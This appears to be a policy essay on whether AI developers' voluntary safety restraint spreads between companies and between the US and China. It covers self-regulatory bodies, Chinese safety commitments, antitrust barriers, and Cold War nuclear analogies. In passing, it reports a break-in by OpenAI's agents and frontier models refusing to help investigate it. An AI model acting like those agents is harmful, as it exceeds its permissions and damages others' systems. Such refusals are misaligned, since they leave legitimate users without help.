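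Independent checks matter even more for technical safeguards that outsiders cannot verify themselves. *Beyond Training* (2026) assesses 20 ways of governing AI models while they are in use, under four political scenarios. Industry self-regulation without an independent certifier is the weakest of the four. It is the only scenario that rules out any of the measures, and the three it rules out all need a trusted third party to verify a company's claims. Only one measure, monitoring a model's written reasoning, is more useful under self-regulation than in the other scenarios.

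AI differs most from INPO on penalties. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that when Anthropic loosened its policy in May 2025, no outside body could object or demand a justification. California can now fine a company that breaks its own framework, but the company can rewrite the framework first. INPO's members could not lower the commission's requirements.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that might eventually impose penalties. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they want to model it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. In July, Demis Hassabis proposed such a body to test the most powerful systems before release. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* says the companies intend to proceed without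 government oversight and hope to launch by early 2027.

A private AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, would lack an important part of what makes FINRA work. FINRA can fine brokers and expel them from the industry, and it answers to a government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. An AI company could leave a private body that tried to hold back its model. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) argues that self-regulators in finance can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. The commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered a body for oil companies like INPO, the nuclear industry's safety organisation, but its co-chairman said that any such body would come on top of strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, *Nuclear Safety Model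 May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, 2010).

Firms in finance and aviation regulate themselves partly because they expect harsher rules if they don't. Victor worries that AI differs most from other self-regulating industries in this respect, because he thinks the American government can no longer credibly threaten such rules. California's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests that states still can to some extent.

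It is harder to judge whether AI companies share a fate. Nash found that American trade associations impose environmental codes only in industries that the public and government see as unsafe or untrustworthy. AI fits that description after the summer's incidents, and Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* applies Rees's phrase "hostages of one another" to the AI companies. But Victor doubts that any incident so far was serious enough to produce a real system of self-regulation.

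Fear of a shared disaster is also in tension with Anthropic's theory of a race to the top. That fear is strongest when the public blames the whole industry for one company's failure. A race to the top depends on recruits and customers telling companies apart, so that a careful company gains at a careless one's expense. Both pressures can work, but the more Anthropic stands out, the less a rival's accident hurts it and the less reason it has to help that rival improve.

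An exporter can show a customer its ISO 14001 certificate, but no comparable certificate exists for a frontier developer's safety practices. Trout notes that business customers find it very hard to assess the risks of AI systems on their own. Insurers could assess those risks for them, although the policies on offer cover only small and medium accidents. RAND's options include a government programme to authorize AI developers for federal use, which would make the government the kind of demanding buyer that helped ISO 14001 to spread.

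### Where the comparison breaks down

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, finds that researchers who look to nuclear power for lessons on domestic AI safety tend to be optimistic. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* draws eight lessons from aviation and nuclear power, and makes five recommendations to industry groups and two to national regulators. Some of INPO's advantages carry over to AI. King and Lenox thought INPO benefited from having few members, and Victor points out that a handful of firms control most of the frontier, so a small group could cover it.

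But a small group of leaders that writes the rules can also use them to keep others out. In CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*, Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, accuses the largest American AI companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Antitrust law limits the penalties competitors can impose on one another, which is partly why the chemical association had so little control over its members.

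The biggest difference between nuclear power and AI is competition. King and Lenox note, following Rees, that government regulation reduced competition between nuclear operators. A utility that shut a reactor for repairs lost money, but it did not have to fear losing its customers to a utility in the next state. An AI company that stops to fix a problem may lose its lead. Nuclear power was therefore a favourable setting for self-regulation, and its success there is fairly weak evidence that companies competing as fiercely as AI developers would accept the same discipline.

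AI also changes much faster than nuclear power. INPO's inspectors can return to the same reactor for decades and learn what good operation looks like, while frontier developers replace their models every few months. Most of the inspectors come from the nuclear industry because it employs the best experts. Victor expects AI companies to hesitate to lend key staff or expose their intellectual property, though he thinks enough engineers worry about AI safety to staff a well-paid review body.

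Finally, AI has no measure of harm comparable to pounds of arsenic emitted. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law made every large factory report its emissions, and they warned that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. The closest measure for AI is a count of incidents, such as the 80 that California attributes to OpenAI. Unless every developer must report incidents under the same definition, the company that looks hardest for them will appear the most dangerous.

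## Whether the commitments reached Chinese developers

Chinese AI developers compete with American ones but answer to a government with its own plans for AI and its own reasons to distrust American proposals. Their behavior is therefore the closest company-level evidence on whether restraint can spread between rival states. According to METR, none of the three that signed the Seoul Commitments (Zhipu, now Z.ai; MiniMax; and 01.AI) had published a framework by December 2025.

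None of the three Chinese signatories had published the promised framework, and neither had five of the seventeen from other countries. The Chinese record looks distinctive compared with all twenty signatories, but it isn't clearly different from that of the other non-American companies. If the eight failures had fallen at random among the twenty signatories, they would have included all three Chinese companies about 5 percent of the time. Six of the failures were among the nine signatories from outside the United States, and if those six had fallen at random among the nine, they would have included all three Chinese companies about 24 percent of the time.

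Western companies also got failing grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), and the institute called inadequate safety "a global problem, not a regional one".

### The promise that Chinese companies did sign

In December 2024, 17 companies signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) of the China AI Industry Alliance, an industry consortium guided by China's industry ministry. The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI.

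*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organizers of the Seoul Commitments had approached Chinese companies before the 2024 summit, but only Zhipu signed at the time. Seven months later, 16 more companies accepted the domestic version. The two texts differ most on the promises that could require a company to give something up.

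| Subject | Seoul Commitments | Chinese commitments of December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Set the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain the choice, and monitor how close a model is | "Proactively define realistic safety risk baselines" |
| Stopping | Do not develop or deploy a model if safeguards cannot keep its risks below the threshold | No such promise, only processes for identifying and reducing risks |
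| Publication | Publish a safety framework by the Paris summit | Disclose safety measures and each model's abilities and limits, with no framework and no date |
| Outside checks | Consider outside tests where appropriate, and explain what part outsiders play, if any | Accept "the oversight of all stakeholders", with no outside tests |
| Testing | Assess severe risks before release and, where appropriate, during training | Have specialists attack a model before its release or update, and test its reliability in fields such as healthcare and finance |
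| Openly released models | Protect the weights of unreleased models | Take "appropriate safety measures" for open-source projects |

The Chinese baselines resemble thresholds, and Pistillo cites them as part of a similar initiative. But the signatories did not say what severity of risk a baseline must represent or what they would do if a model crossed it. A company could exceed its own baseline and continue as before without breaking its commitment. In the Chinese text of a 2025 update, the phrase translated as "realistic" means "suited to actual needs", which gives companies even more room to choose a convenient level.

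The gap is smaller on outside checks, because companies that signed in Seoul only had to explain how outsiders were involved, "if at all". The Chinese promise is firmer than most of the published frameworks in one respect, since each company must name a leader responsible for AI safety.

The alliance's members updated their promise in July 2025, and five more companies joined. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a new line on the abuse of AI in "frontier fields" may refer to catastrophic misuse. But the update dropped a reference to assessing "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents, and it added neither a threshold nor a promise to stop.

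### Thresholds from Chinese researchers

The idea that a dangerous ability should trigger a set response reached China, but researchers took it up before companies did. In July 2025, the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, released a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework for other developers to adopt.

As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the framework has two kinds of line. When a model approaches a yellow line, its developer should add protection and oversight before continuing. Crossing a red line can lead the developer to restrict further development or withhold the model from the public. A model crosses one red line if it makes harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread, and the framework names the tests of biological knowledge a developer should use to check for this. The framework also sets detailed thresholds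 for hacking and loss of control.

This is much closer to Anthropic's 2023 policy than anything the 17 companies signed. But it is a template, like the examples METR offers, and METR lists no leading Chinese company as having published its own version. Zhang and colleagues recommend that Chinese regulators make such policies mandatory, which suggests they don't expect voluntary adoption to be enough.

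At least one company, DeepSeek, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive hacking without publishing a framework or disclosing the results. That would count as a safety practice, but not one that a rival could observe and match.

### American example, Chinese regulators or shared science

Singer argues that the Chinese commitments were "directly inspired by Seoul", because some of the language is identical. He also argues that China tends to launch a domestic version of an idea before joining an international one. For example, it announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the declaration at Britain's 2023 summit. On this view, presenting an imported idea as Chinese makes it politically acceptable.

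There is a good argument that the Chinese companies borrowed from the Seoul text, but the overlap consists mainly of attacking their own models to find flaws, reporting the models' abilities and limits, researching their risks, and using AI to address pressing social problems. American companies had promised the White House all of this before Anthropic published its policy. The Seoul text resembles Anthropic's policy in its thresholds and its promise to stop, and the Chinese version omits both. If an American example influenced the Chinese companies, it was mostly the older, less demanding White House commitments.

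Chinese regulation explains the rest of the text better. Since August 2023, developers whose public services could influence opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. This rule also predates Anthropic's policy. A national standard from April 2025 lists 31 categories of risk, including forbidden content, discrimination and unreliable service. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such rules mainly target harmful content and security problems, not catastrophes. The companies' promises have a similar emphasis and even include encrypting business data.

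Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive to a government that wanted to show it was embracing AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. The companies also had reason to expect that a pledge might become law. An earlier pledge from the same alliance and the alliance's recommendations in 2019 and 2020 formed the basis of Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The 17 signatures are therefore better understood as one decision coordinated by a body close to a ministry than as 17 independent decisions to follow a competitor.

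The regulators are hard to separate from the companies, though, because companies help write the rules. A translation from Georgetown University's CSET lists DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei Cloud among the organizations behind one safety standard for generative AI.

Contact between Chinese and foreign scientists probably explains the concern with catastrophe. In September 2024, Chinese experts including Andrew Yao and Xue Lan joined foreign colleagues in asking governments to prepare for AI emergencies. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a proposal for managing frontier risks by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. Ó hÉigeartaigh was one of the reviewers who graded Western companies' policies in 2023. Chinese researchers can get these ideas through such contacts, regardless of Anthropic's competitive position.

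Regulators have moved in the same direction. The second version of a government-backed AI Safety Governance Framework, issued in September 2025, added preventing loss of control as a principle. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the framework also warned that openly released models make it easier for criminals to build malicious ones, but offered only a vague countermeasure. A third version followed in September 2026. All three explanations therefore have some support, and the example of American companies' restraint has the least.

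### Outside testing by a state institute

China also has outside checks on AI models, but they differ from embedded evaluators. In 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, tested the safety of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. One measure was how often people without expertise could get a model to write complete attack code.

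Unlike an embedded evaluator, CAICT doesn't need the companies' agreement on what it publishes, and it published unfavourable ratings. But it answers to a government whose priorities include controlling models' output. In a joint test with Ant Group, it found that 6 percent of the reasoning by DeepSeek's R1 touched on sensitive categories, and it classified this as a new kind of "content security risk". An American developer would learn little from that result about whether DeepSeek was careful with catastrophic risks.

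### Z.ai delays the release of a model

Z.ai, which had not published a framework, is the clearest Chinese case of restraint. It launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) compared the model with American ones. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It had a commercial reason to release them quickly, since Chinese developers have attracted users largely by letting them download and modify models.

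Z.ai's delay came four months after Anthropic announced that it was withholding Mythos, so Z.ai may have been imitating Anthropic. But a company that has built a strong hacking tool has its own reasons to be careful. Z.ai presented the release as a help to defenders and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. The delay could give defenders time but could not prevent later misuse, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public.

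American safeguards had also just created demand for a Chinese model. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, the previous version, to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents after American frontier models refused to help because of their safeguards. A company that restricts its model can thus send legitimate users to a rival, which weakens the rival's incentive to add the same restrictions.

By October, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* had reported curbs on offensive hacking in Moonshot AI's Kimi model and a new safety department at ByteDance. Chinese companies were evidently paying some attention to safety, but domestic pressure and growing capabilities explain these steps at least as well as an American example does. The newsletter also covered new Chinese controls on AI exports. If Beijing limits releases for its own strategic reasons, it will be even harder to tell why a Chinese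 company has delayed a model.

### How Beijing answered the calls to slow down

In his September essay, Amodei asked American companies to restrain themselves, but he wanted Washington to restrain China. He warned that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger", according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wanted an eventual agreement with Beijing, a ban on selling China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and action against smuggling and remote access to data centres abroad.

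Beijing replied within two days to the proposal to slow AI development. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor* reports that Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that stoking fear and confrontation would only damage the global governance of AI. A column in the state-run Global Times called the plan a quiet Cold War and argued that excluding China would make a loss of control more likely. Four days after Beijing's reply, Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the companies whose executives had called for a slowdown were still expanding their computing power, releasing models and preparing share sales.

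The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*, a Russian account of Washington Post reporting, also presents an article by China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, as part of the response. The quoted passages are about American limits on access to technology. Chen's article appeared in a journal on the same weekend as Amodei's essay, so he had probably written it before the essay came out. It is better evidence of why Chinese officials distrusted the proposal than of how they reacted to it.

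The state-run China Daily objected to the companies' proposed coordination, comparing it to a club that drafts its rules before announcing the guest list, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. The newspaper still supported cooperation on risks that neither country could manage alone.

In the two-company game, a rival has reason to be careful if it gets something in return. Amodei's essay offered Chinese developers little in return for slowing down, because the chip restrictions he wanted would apply either way. State media had other reasons to attack an American company, but the objection would hold without them. Amodei told CBS News that the hardest dilemma for his proposal was that China might not slow down too.

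Chinese companies said less in public than the state did. Chinese developers released 16 models in one month while Amodei was urging restraint, according to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*. They must have begun work on most of these models before he wrote, and Google was also releasing models quickly that autumn, so the count shows only that they did not visibly pause. A DeepSeek engineer who worked on its V4.1 models rejected slowing down because he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable.

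His answer shows why the pressures in Amodei's theory may not affect Chinese developers. Customers who want cheap models they can run themselves won't penalize DeepSeek for being less cautious than Anthropic. Anthropic also declines to sell to companies based in China, so it can't use its standing with those buyers to influence their other suppliers.

The reaction was similar in December, after both Amodei and Altman had published further essays. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI, said that "development is paramount" (Kanchwala, 2026, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*). Gong Ke, who heads a state-linked AI strategy institute, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests.

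Both men still accepted some limits. Gao would restrict systems that could exceed their original design or rewrite their own goals, and Gong called for mandatory incident reporting. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the discussion, warned that developers might not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. Anthropic had given much the same reason for loosening its policy. The disagreement was more about whether American companies should decide the response than about whether the danger was real. But none of the three speaks for a leading commercial developer.

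### What Chinese-language sources might add

Most counts of safety frameworks depend on documents that researchers outside China can find and read, so they could miss a policy that a Chinese company published only in Chinese or filed with a regulator. Researchers are fairly unlikely to have missed a framework from a Seoul signatory, because the company would have had an obvious reason to tell the British and South Korean governments that it had kept its promise. Internal testing is much easier to miss, as DeepSeek's undisclosed evaluations show.

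Chinese institutions also publish many documents that these comparisons rarely include. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance, is meant to give industry a common framework for its safety practices. Such a document could show whether Chinese companies have working thresholds under another name. The security assessments that companies submit before releasing a model would be better evidence, since they would show what a developer tested and what it changed as a result.

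Zhang and colleagues quote the December 2024 signatories as promising "alignment checks" and continuous testing throughout a model's life. Neither phrase appears in the English text of the commitments, so the quotations may come from a different version or translation. Press coverage is also selective. *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (谢, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, covered the Hong Kong forum without mentioning the dispute over slowing down, whereas English headlines presented the forum mainly as a rejection of Anthropic and OpenAI.

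## How far the company evidence carries over to states

The last step of Amodei's plan is coordination between the United States and China. Even if every American company followed Anthropic's example, the plan would still depend on how governments respond to one another's restraint, and the company record is only indirect evidence about that. Governments and companies differ in what pushes them to follow a rival, how well they can observe a rival's conduct, and what they can do about cheating. Only some of these differences make restraint less likely to spread between states; the others make it more likely.

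### Reputation, law and the number of players

In Amodei's theory, a careless company loses recruits and customers to a careful one. The American and Chinese governments barely compete for either on their safety records. Someone who turns down a job at OpenAI can take one at Anthropic in the same city, but few researchers choose between working for the two governments. The penalty for going fast in the two-company game is therefore probably close to zero between states, unless voters or allied governments impose one.

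Expert advice spreads between countries more easily, as the thresholds proposed by Chinese researchers suggest. Governments can also reach similar conclusions independently, as Zhang and colleagues say China, the EU and American states have done on catastrophic risk. China's national emergency plan of February 2025, for example, lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. If two governments come to fear the same accident, they may take similar precautions without either following the other. That would be good for safety, but it would not be evidence that one government's restraint leads others to follow.

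The lack of a higher authority is a clearer disadvantage for states. Most AI companies published frameworks only after governments set a deadline, and California then made the promises enforceable. Nobody can set a deadline for both the United States and China, or fine either of them for missing it. States can sign treaties, but each can usually leave after giving notice. The United States gave Russia six months' notice before it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Such a treaty is weaker than a law but firmer than a safety framework, which a company can rewrite without warning its rivals.

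A government can also decide for all of its companies at once, so an agreement between the United States and China would need only two main parties, while a company that leads by example has to win over each rival separately. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, having fewer players can make up for greater hostility. With the capability ceiling at 1, five companies with an enmity of 0.4 would choose the same safety level as two states with full enmity, and the chance of disaster would be 50 percent in both races.

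### Power, survival and secrecy

Companies mostly want to earn money, and a rival's gain is only partly their loss. States also worry about what a stronger rival could do to them. To model this worry, suppose that each player in the two-company game subtracts from its own payoff a fraction *w* of its rival's. With *w* at 0.5, each player gets 2 instead of 4 when both are careful, and 1 instead of 2 when both race. If only one races, it gets 5.25 and the careful player gets −2.25.

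The gain from exploiting a careful rival rises from 1.5 to 3.25, so the penalty needed to remove it more than doubles. A player that turns careful while its rival races loses 3.25 if the rival does not follow and gains only 1 if it does. For moving first to be worthwhile, it must be more than 76 percent sure that the rival will follow, compared with 43 percent in the original game. If *w* reaches 1, so that each player dislikes its rival's gains as much as it values its own, being careful together is worth no more than racing together, and the two have nothing to bargain over.

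Fear for survival can push the other way, because a state that expects a race to destroy both sides has a reason to stop whatever its rival does. But concern about relative power means that two hostile states would need to fear AI much more than two companies would before either slowed down alone. With *w* at 0.5, "both fast" becomes unstable only if each side's own payoff from racing together falls below −4.5, instead of below 0.5.

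Secrecy makes shared restraint harder for states than for companies. An AI company has to release its models to earn money from them, so its rivals find out roughly what it can do, usually within months. A government can keep a military or intelligence programme hidden for years. Fudenberg and Koh found that firms can sustain a shared pace only if the delay before they discover each other's progress is short enough, and a state could easily hide a programme for longer than that. Governments have satellites and intelligence services, which companies lack, and a very large data centre is difficult to hide, but a photograph of one doesn't show what its owners are training.

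States have stronger remedies than companies do when they discover cheating. In the company game, a penalty of 3 deterred pretenders only if outsiders caught more than half of them. If a state could impose a penalty of 10, through sanctions or by withdrawing from an agreement the cheater valued, inspectors would need to catch only about one cheater in seven to deter cheating. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 provided for such inspections by letting American and Soviet officials visit each other's missile sites.

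A threat to retaliate deters only if the punisher has penalties left to impose. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, and Amodei wants those restrictions to continue alongside any coordination on safety. Washington could threaten tighter controls or offer to relax the existing ones in return for verified restraint. The argument for keeping them is that an American lead gives the United States time to be careful. That may be right, but if Washington treats the controls as permanent to protect its lead, it can't also offer to relax them as a reward for China slowing down.

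### What OpenAI asked lawmakers

Competition law may prevent companies from making the kind of agreement that states are free to make. OpenAI asked some members of Congress how far antitrust law would allow an industry-wide slowdown, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI chiede al Congresso USA se rallentare l'IA è legale*. A company can legally delay its own model, but if several competitors agree on a delay, a court might treat it as a deal to restrict supply, whatever their motives.

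In September, OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, had told reporters that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. This is compatible with the position described above, because those talks seemed to be about safety cooperation and not a broader agreement to slow down, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relays a Bloomberg report.

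Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Amodei asked for a narrower waiver covering joint work on safety measures. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of such requests because they could protect the leading companies from challengers. Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies raised the same objection, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

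The proposal that got furthest in Congress, from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, would have let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported the attempt to attach an exemption to the annual defense bill, and Bloomberg's source said the bill's drafters had included it. Sharing warnings about a dangerous model is useful, but the proposal would not have settled whether companies may agree on when to train the next one.

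Experts disagree about whether companies need an antitrust exemption. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors whether courts can already distinguish genuine, narrow safety cooperation from collusion, or whether a coordinated slowdown needs special protection. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose a way to organize safety talks without one.

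The legal doubt helps to explain why companies announced no joint slowdown in 2026. It doesn't explain why no rival visibly matched Anthropic's delay to pretraining, since Google or OpenAI could each have postponed a model on its own. Following an example is lawful, and Amodei's theory predicts that rivals will do it. The law mainly blocks agreements in which each company slows down because the others have promised to, and the conditional game suggests that such agreements would work better than an example.

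### Two opposite conclusions from the same record

The weak spread of restraint among AI companies is weak evidence about what a negotiated and inspected agreement between states could achieve. Some people argue that if restraint barely spreads among companies that share a city, a legal system and much of their staff, it will certainly not spread among hostile governments. This assumes that companies had the easier task in every respect that matters. They had an easier time with reputation, secrecy and law, but they could not safely agree to slow down together, had no right to inspect one another, and could punish a cheat only by racing or complaining. States can agree to joint limits, negotiate inspections and punish violations in other ways.

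A narrower version of the pessimistic argument holds up better. The company evidence suggests fairly strongly that if one government slowed its AI programme alone, offered its rival nothing in return and let nobody check, the rival would not follow, because companies did not match comparable sacrifices even when recruits, customers and journalists were watching.

Most companies published frameworks only after governments had set a deadline, and states have no one to set one for them. This weakens the argument some people make that governments would follow a careful rival because companies did. The best evidence of one company following another without a deadline or a law is OpenAI's first framework and Altman's same-day promise to admit evaluators. Both cases involved two companies that recruit from the same pool and work with the same evaluator, METR. The nearest equivalent between governments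 would be a matching announcement that requires little of either side, and the record gives some reason to expect such announcements.

The company record is also not entirely separate evidence about states, because companies cite the rivalry between states as a reason not to slow down. Amodei writes in his November essay that a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. If fear of China is one reason American companies hold back so little, their behavior partly reflects how the two governments already treat each other. An agreement between the governments could then make it easier for companies to hold back. The companies' failure to do so without one would be a poor guide to whether governments can reach an agreement.

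### Two nuclear cases

The Cold War offers better evidence on how governments respond to a rival's restraint. In two especially useful cases, one side showed restraint first, without a treaty, but the rival's responses were opposite.

| | Soviet test moratorium, 1985–87 | Tactical nuclear withdrawals, 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| What the first mover gave up | All nuclear tests for more than 18 months | Its ground-launched tactical weapons, and tactical weapons aboard ships and attack submarines |
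| Whether the rival could see it | Mostly, with seismometers | Only in part, with no inspections |
| Who followed | The United States did not, and carried out more than 20 tests | The Soviet Union, eight days later |
| What the rival wanted | To continue testing new weapons | To regain control of its own scattered warheads |

On 29 July 1985, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop nuclear testing on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt would last until the end of the year, and longer if the United States stopped too. The United States kept testing, but Gorbachev extended the halt several times. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987, about three weeks after the first American test of that year.

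President Reagan's officials declined to join, arguing that the Soviet Union had completed a busy series of tests just before it stopped, that the United States could not be sure of detecting small explosions, and that it needed tests to develop and check its own weapons. They also remembered an earlier informal moratorium, which the Soviet Union had ended abruptly in 1961 with a large series of tests.

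Verification was probably not the main obstacle. Seismometers can detect all but the smallest underground explosions, and in 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences let American scientists working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, install instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Outsiders could therefore see fairly well that the Soviet Union was making a real sacrifice, and the United States still did not match it. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that contacts between Soviet and Western scientists helped shape Soviet restraint in this period.

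The moratorium did influence American politics. In August 1986, the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest tests if the Soviet Union also held back. Its leaders dropped the measure before Reagan met Gorbachev in Reykjavik that October. A leader's restraint can strengthen people in the rival country who already want the same thing, but in this case they were not strong enough to change the policy. Amodei hopes to influence other companies in a similar way, through their recruits.

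Gorbachev's offer to continue the halt if the United States joined was a conditional promise like the one in the two-company game. Such a promise works only on a rival that would rather have both sides take care than have both race. Reagan's officials apparently thought their country was better off if both sides tested than if neither did, so no conditional promise could have persuaded them, however credible and visible it was.

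The 1991 case turned out differently because both governments by then wanted nearly the same thing. Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for use on or near a battlefield, such as artillery shells. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy its ground-launched tactical weapons and remove the tactical weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same. On 5 October, Gorbachev announced measures that closely matched Bush's and added a new one-year halt to nuclear testing.

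Five weeks before Bush spoke, a coup against Gorbachev had failed. The Soviet Union was breaking up, and thousands of tactical warheads were spread across republics that might soon be independent. Susan Koch, a former American arms control official, describes in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991–1992* (2012) how the fear of losing control of these warheads shaped Bush's offer, which made it easier for Gorbachev to bring them back under control. By May 1992, the last of them had left Ukraine for Russia. American commanders also saw little use left for nuclear artillery, since the shells would have landed on allies or on countries that had just left the Soviet bloc.

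Bush therefore gave up less than Gorbachev had in 1985. The case still counts as reciprocal restraint, because both sides removed real weapons and the Soviet list followed the American one category by category within days. Altman's reply to Amodei is the only response in the AI record that was as quick and specific, and OpenAI took two months to deliver a weaker version of what he had promised. But the coup and the break-up of the Soviet Union changed what both governments wanted before either of them moved, so the American and Soviet cuts had a common cause.

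The withdrawals also show a drawback of acting quickly. Bush and Gorbachev made no provision for inspections, which let them act within weeks instead of spending years on a treaty. American officials later accused Russia of not doing all it had promised, and the two sides had no agreed way to settle the dispute. A quick exchange of promises can remove weapons that both sides are glad to lose, but it works poorly for limits that one side will later want to escape.

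After his 1985 moratorium on nuclear testing failed, Gorbachev announced another in October 1991. The US Congress imposed one in 1992, and neither Russia nor the United States carried out another nuclear explosion in the decades that followed. By 1992 the Soviet Union had dissolved and the United States had less need for new warheads, so it is hard to credit the later halt to Gorbachev's first moratorium. However, the monitoring techniques and scientific contacts from the years of that first moratorium made the later halt easier to trust.

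These are two cases out of many, and historians have studied them partly because they are striking, so they can't show how often governments follow a rival's restraint. But they suggest that the rival's own interest matters more than how much the first mover sacrifices or how easily others can observe it. Advanced AI in 2026 is closer to nuclear testing in 1985 than to nuclear artillery in 1991, because both governments regard it as a growing source of power.

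### From a call to slow down to a US-China dialogue

Amodei published his call to slow down on 12 September 2026, less than two weeks before Chinese President Xi Jinping began a state visit to Washington. The Trump administration rejected slowing AI development but agreed to discuss risks that both countries face. Guancha's *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能"共同风险"* (2026), a Chinese article based on Axios reporting, quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as wanting to prevent the two countries' systems from splitting apart. He expected the talks to cover both AI models whose weights anyone can download and those whose weights are private.

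The first talks took place in the United States before the leaders met. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports, citing China's commerce ministry, that officials held them within the existing trade negotiations. This put AI on an active agenda but left it to officials who mainly dealt with tariffs and rare earths.

Trump and Xi then agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents, but neither government promised to delay, test or give up anything. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are almost identical. Both promise an exchange of views on "risks and benefits" and another meeting in or by November, though the American statement calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese one calls it AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree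 to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also report the dialogue and the alert channel.

The timing is weak evidence that Amodei brought about the incident channel, which he applauded in his November essay. Bessent and his Chinese counterpart already had a negotiating forum, the summit was scheduled, and the summer's incidents had given both governments a reason to want a warning system. China had also been planning for AI emergencies since at least 2025. Amodei's essay may have drawn more attention to the subject in the days before the summit, but the leaders took up the least demanding part of what he wanted.

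An incident channel could still be useful. If an AI agent launched from one country attacked systems in the other, a quick explanation might keep officials from mistaking an accident for a deliberate attack. But each government can share only what it knows. California requires developers to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's law allows 72 hours for safety incidents, but those reports go to state authorities. According to Zhang and colleagues, the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so the federal government is less sure to hear about an incident in time to warn Beijing.

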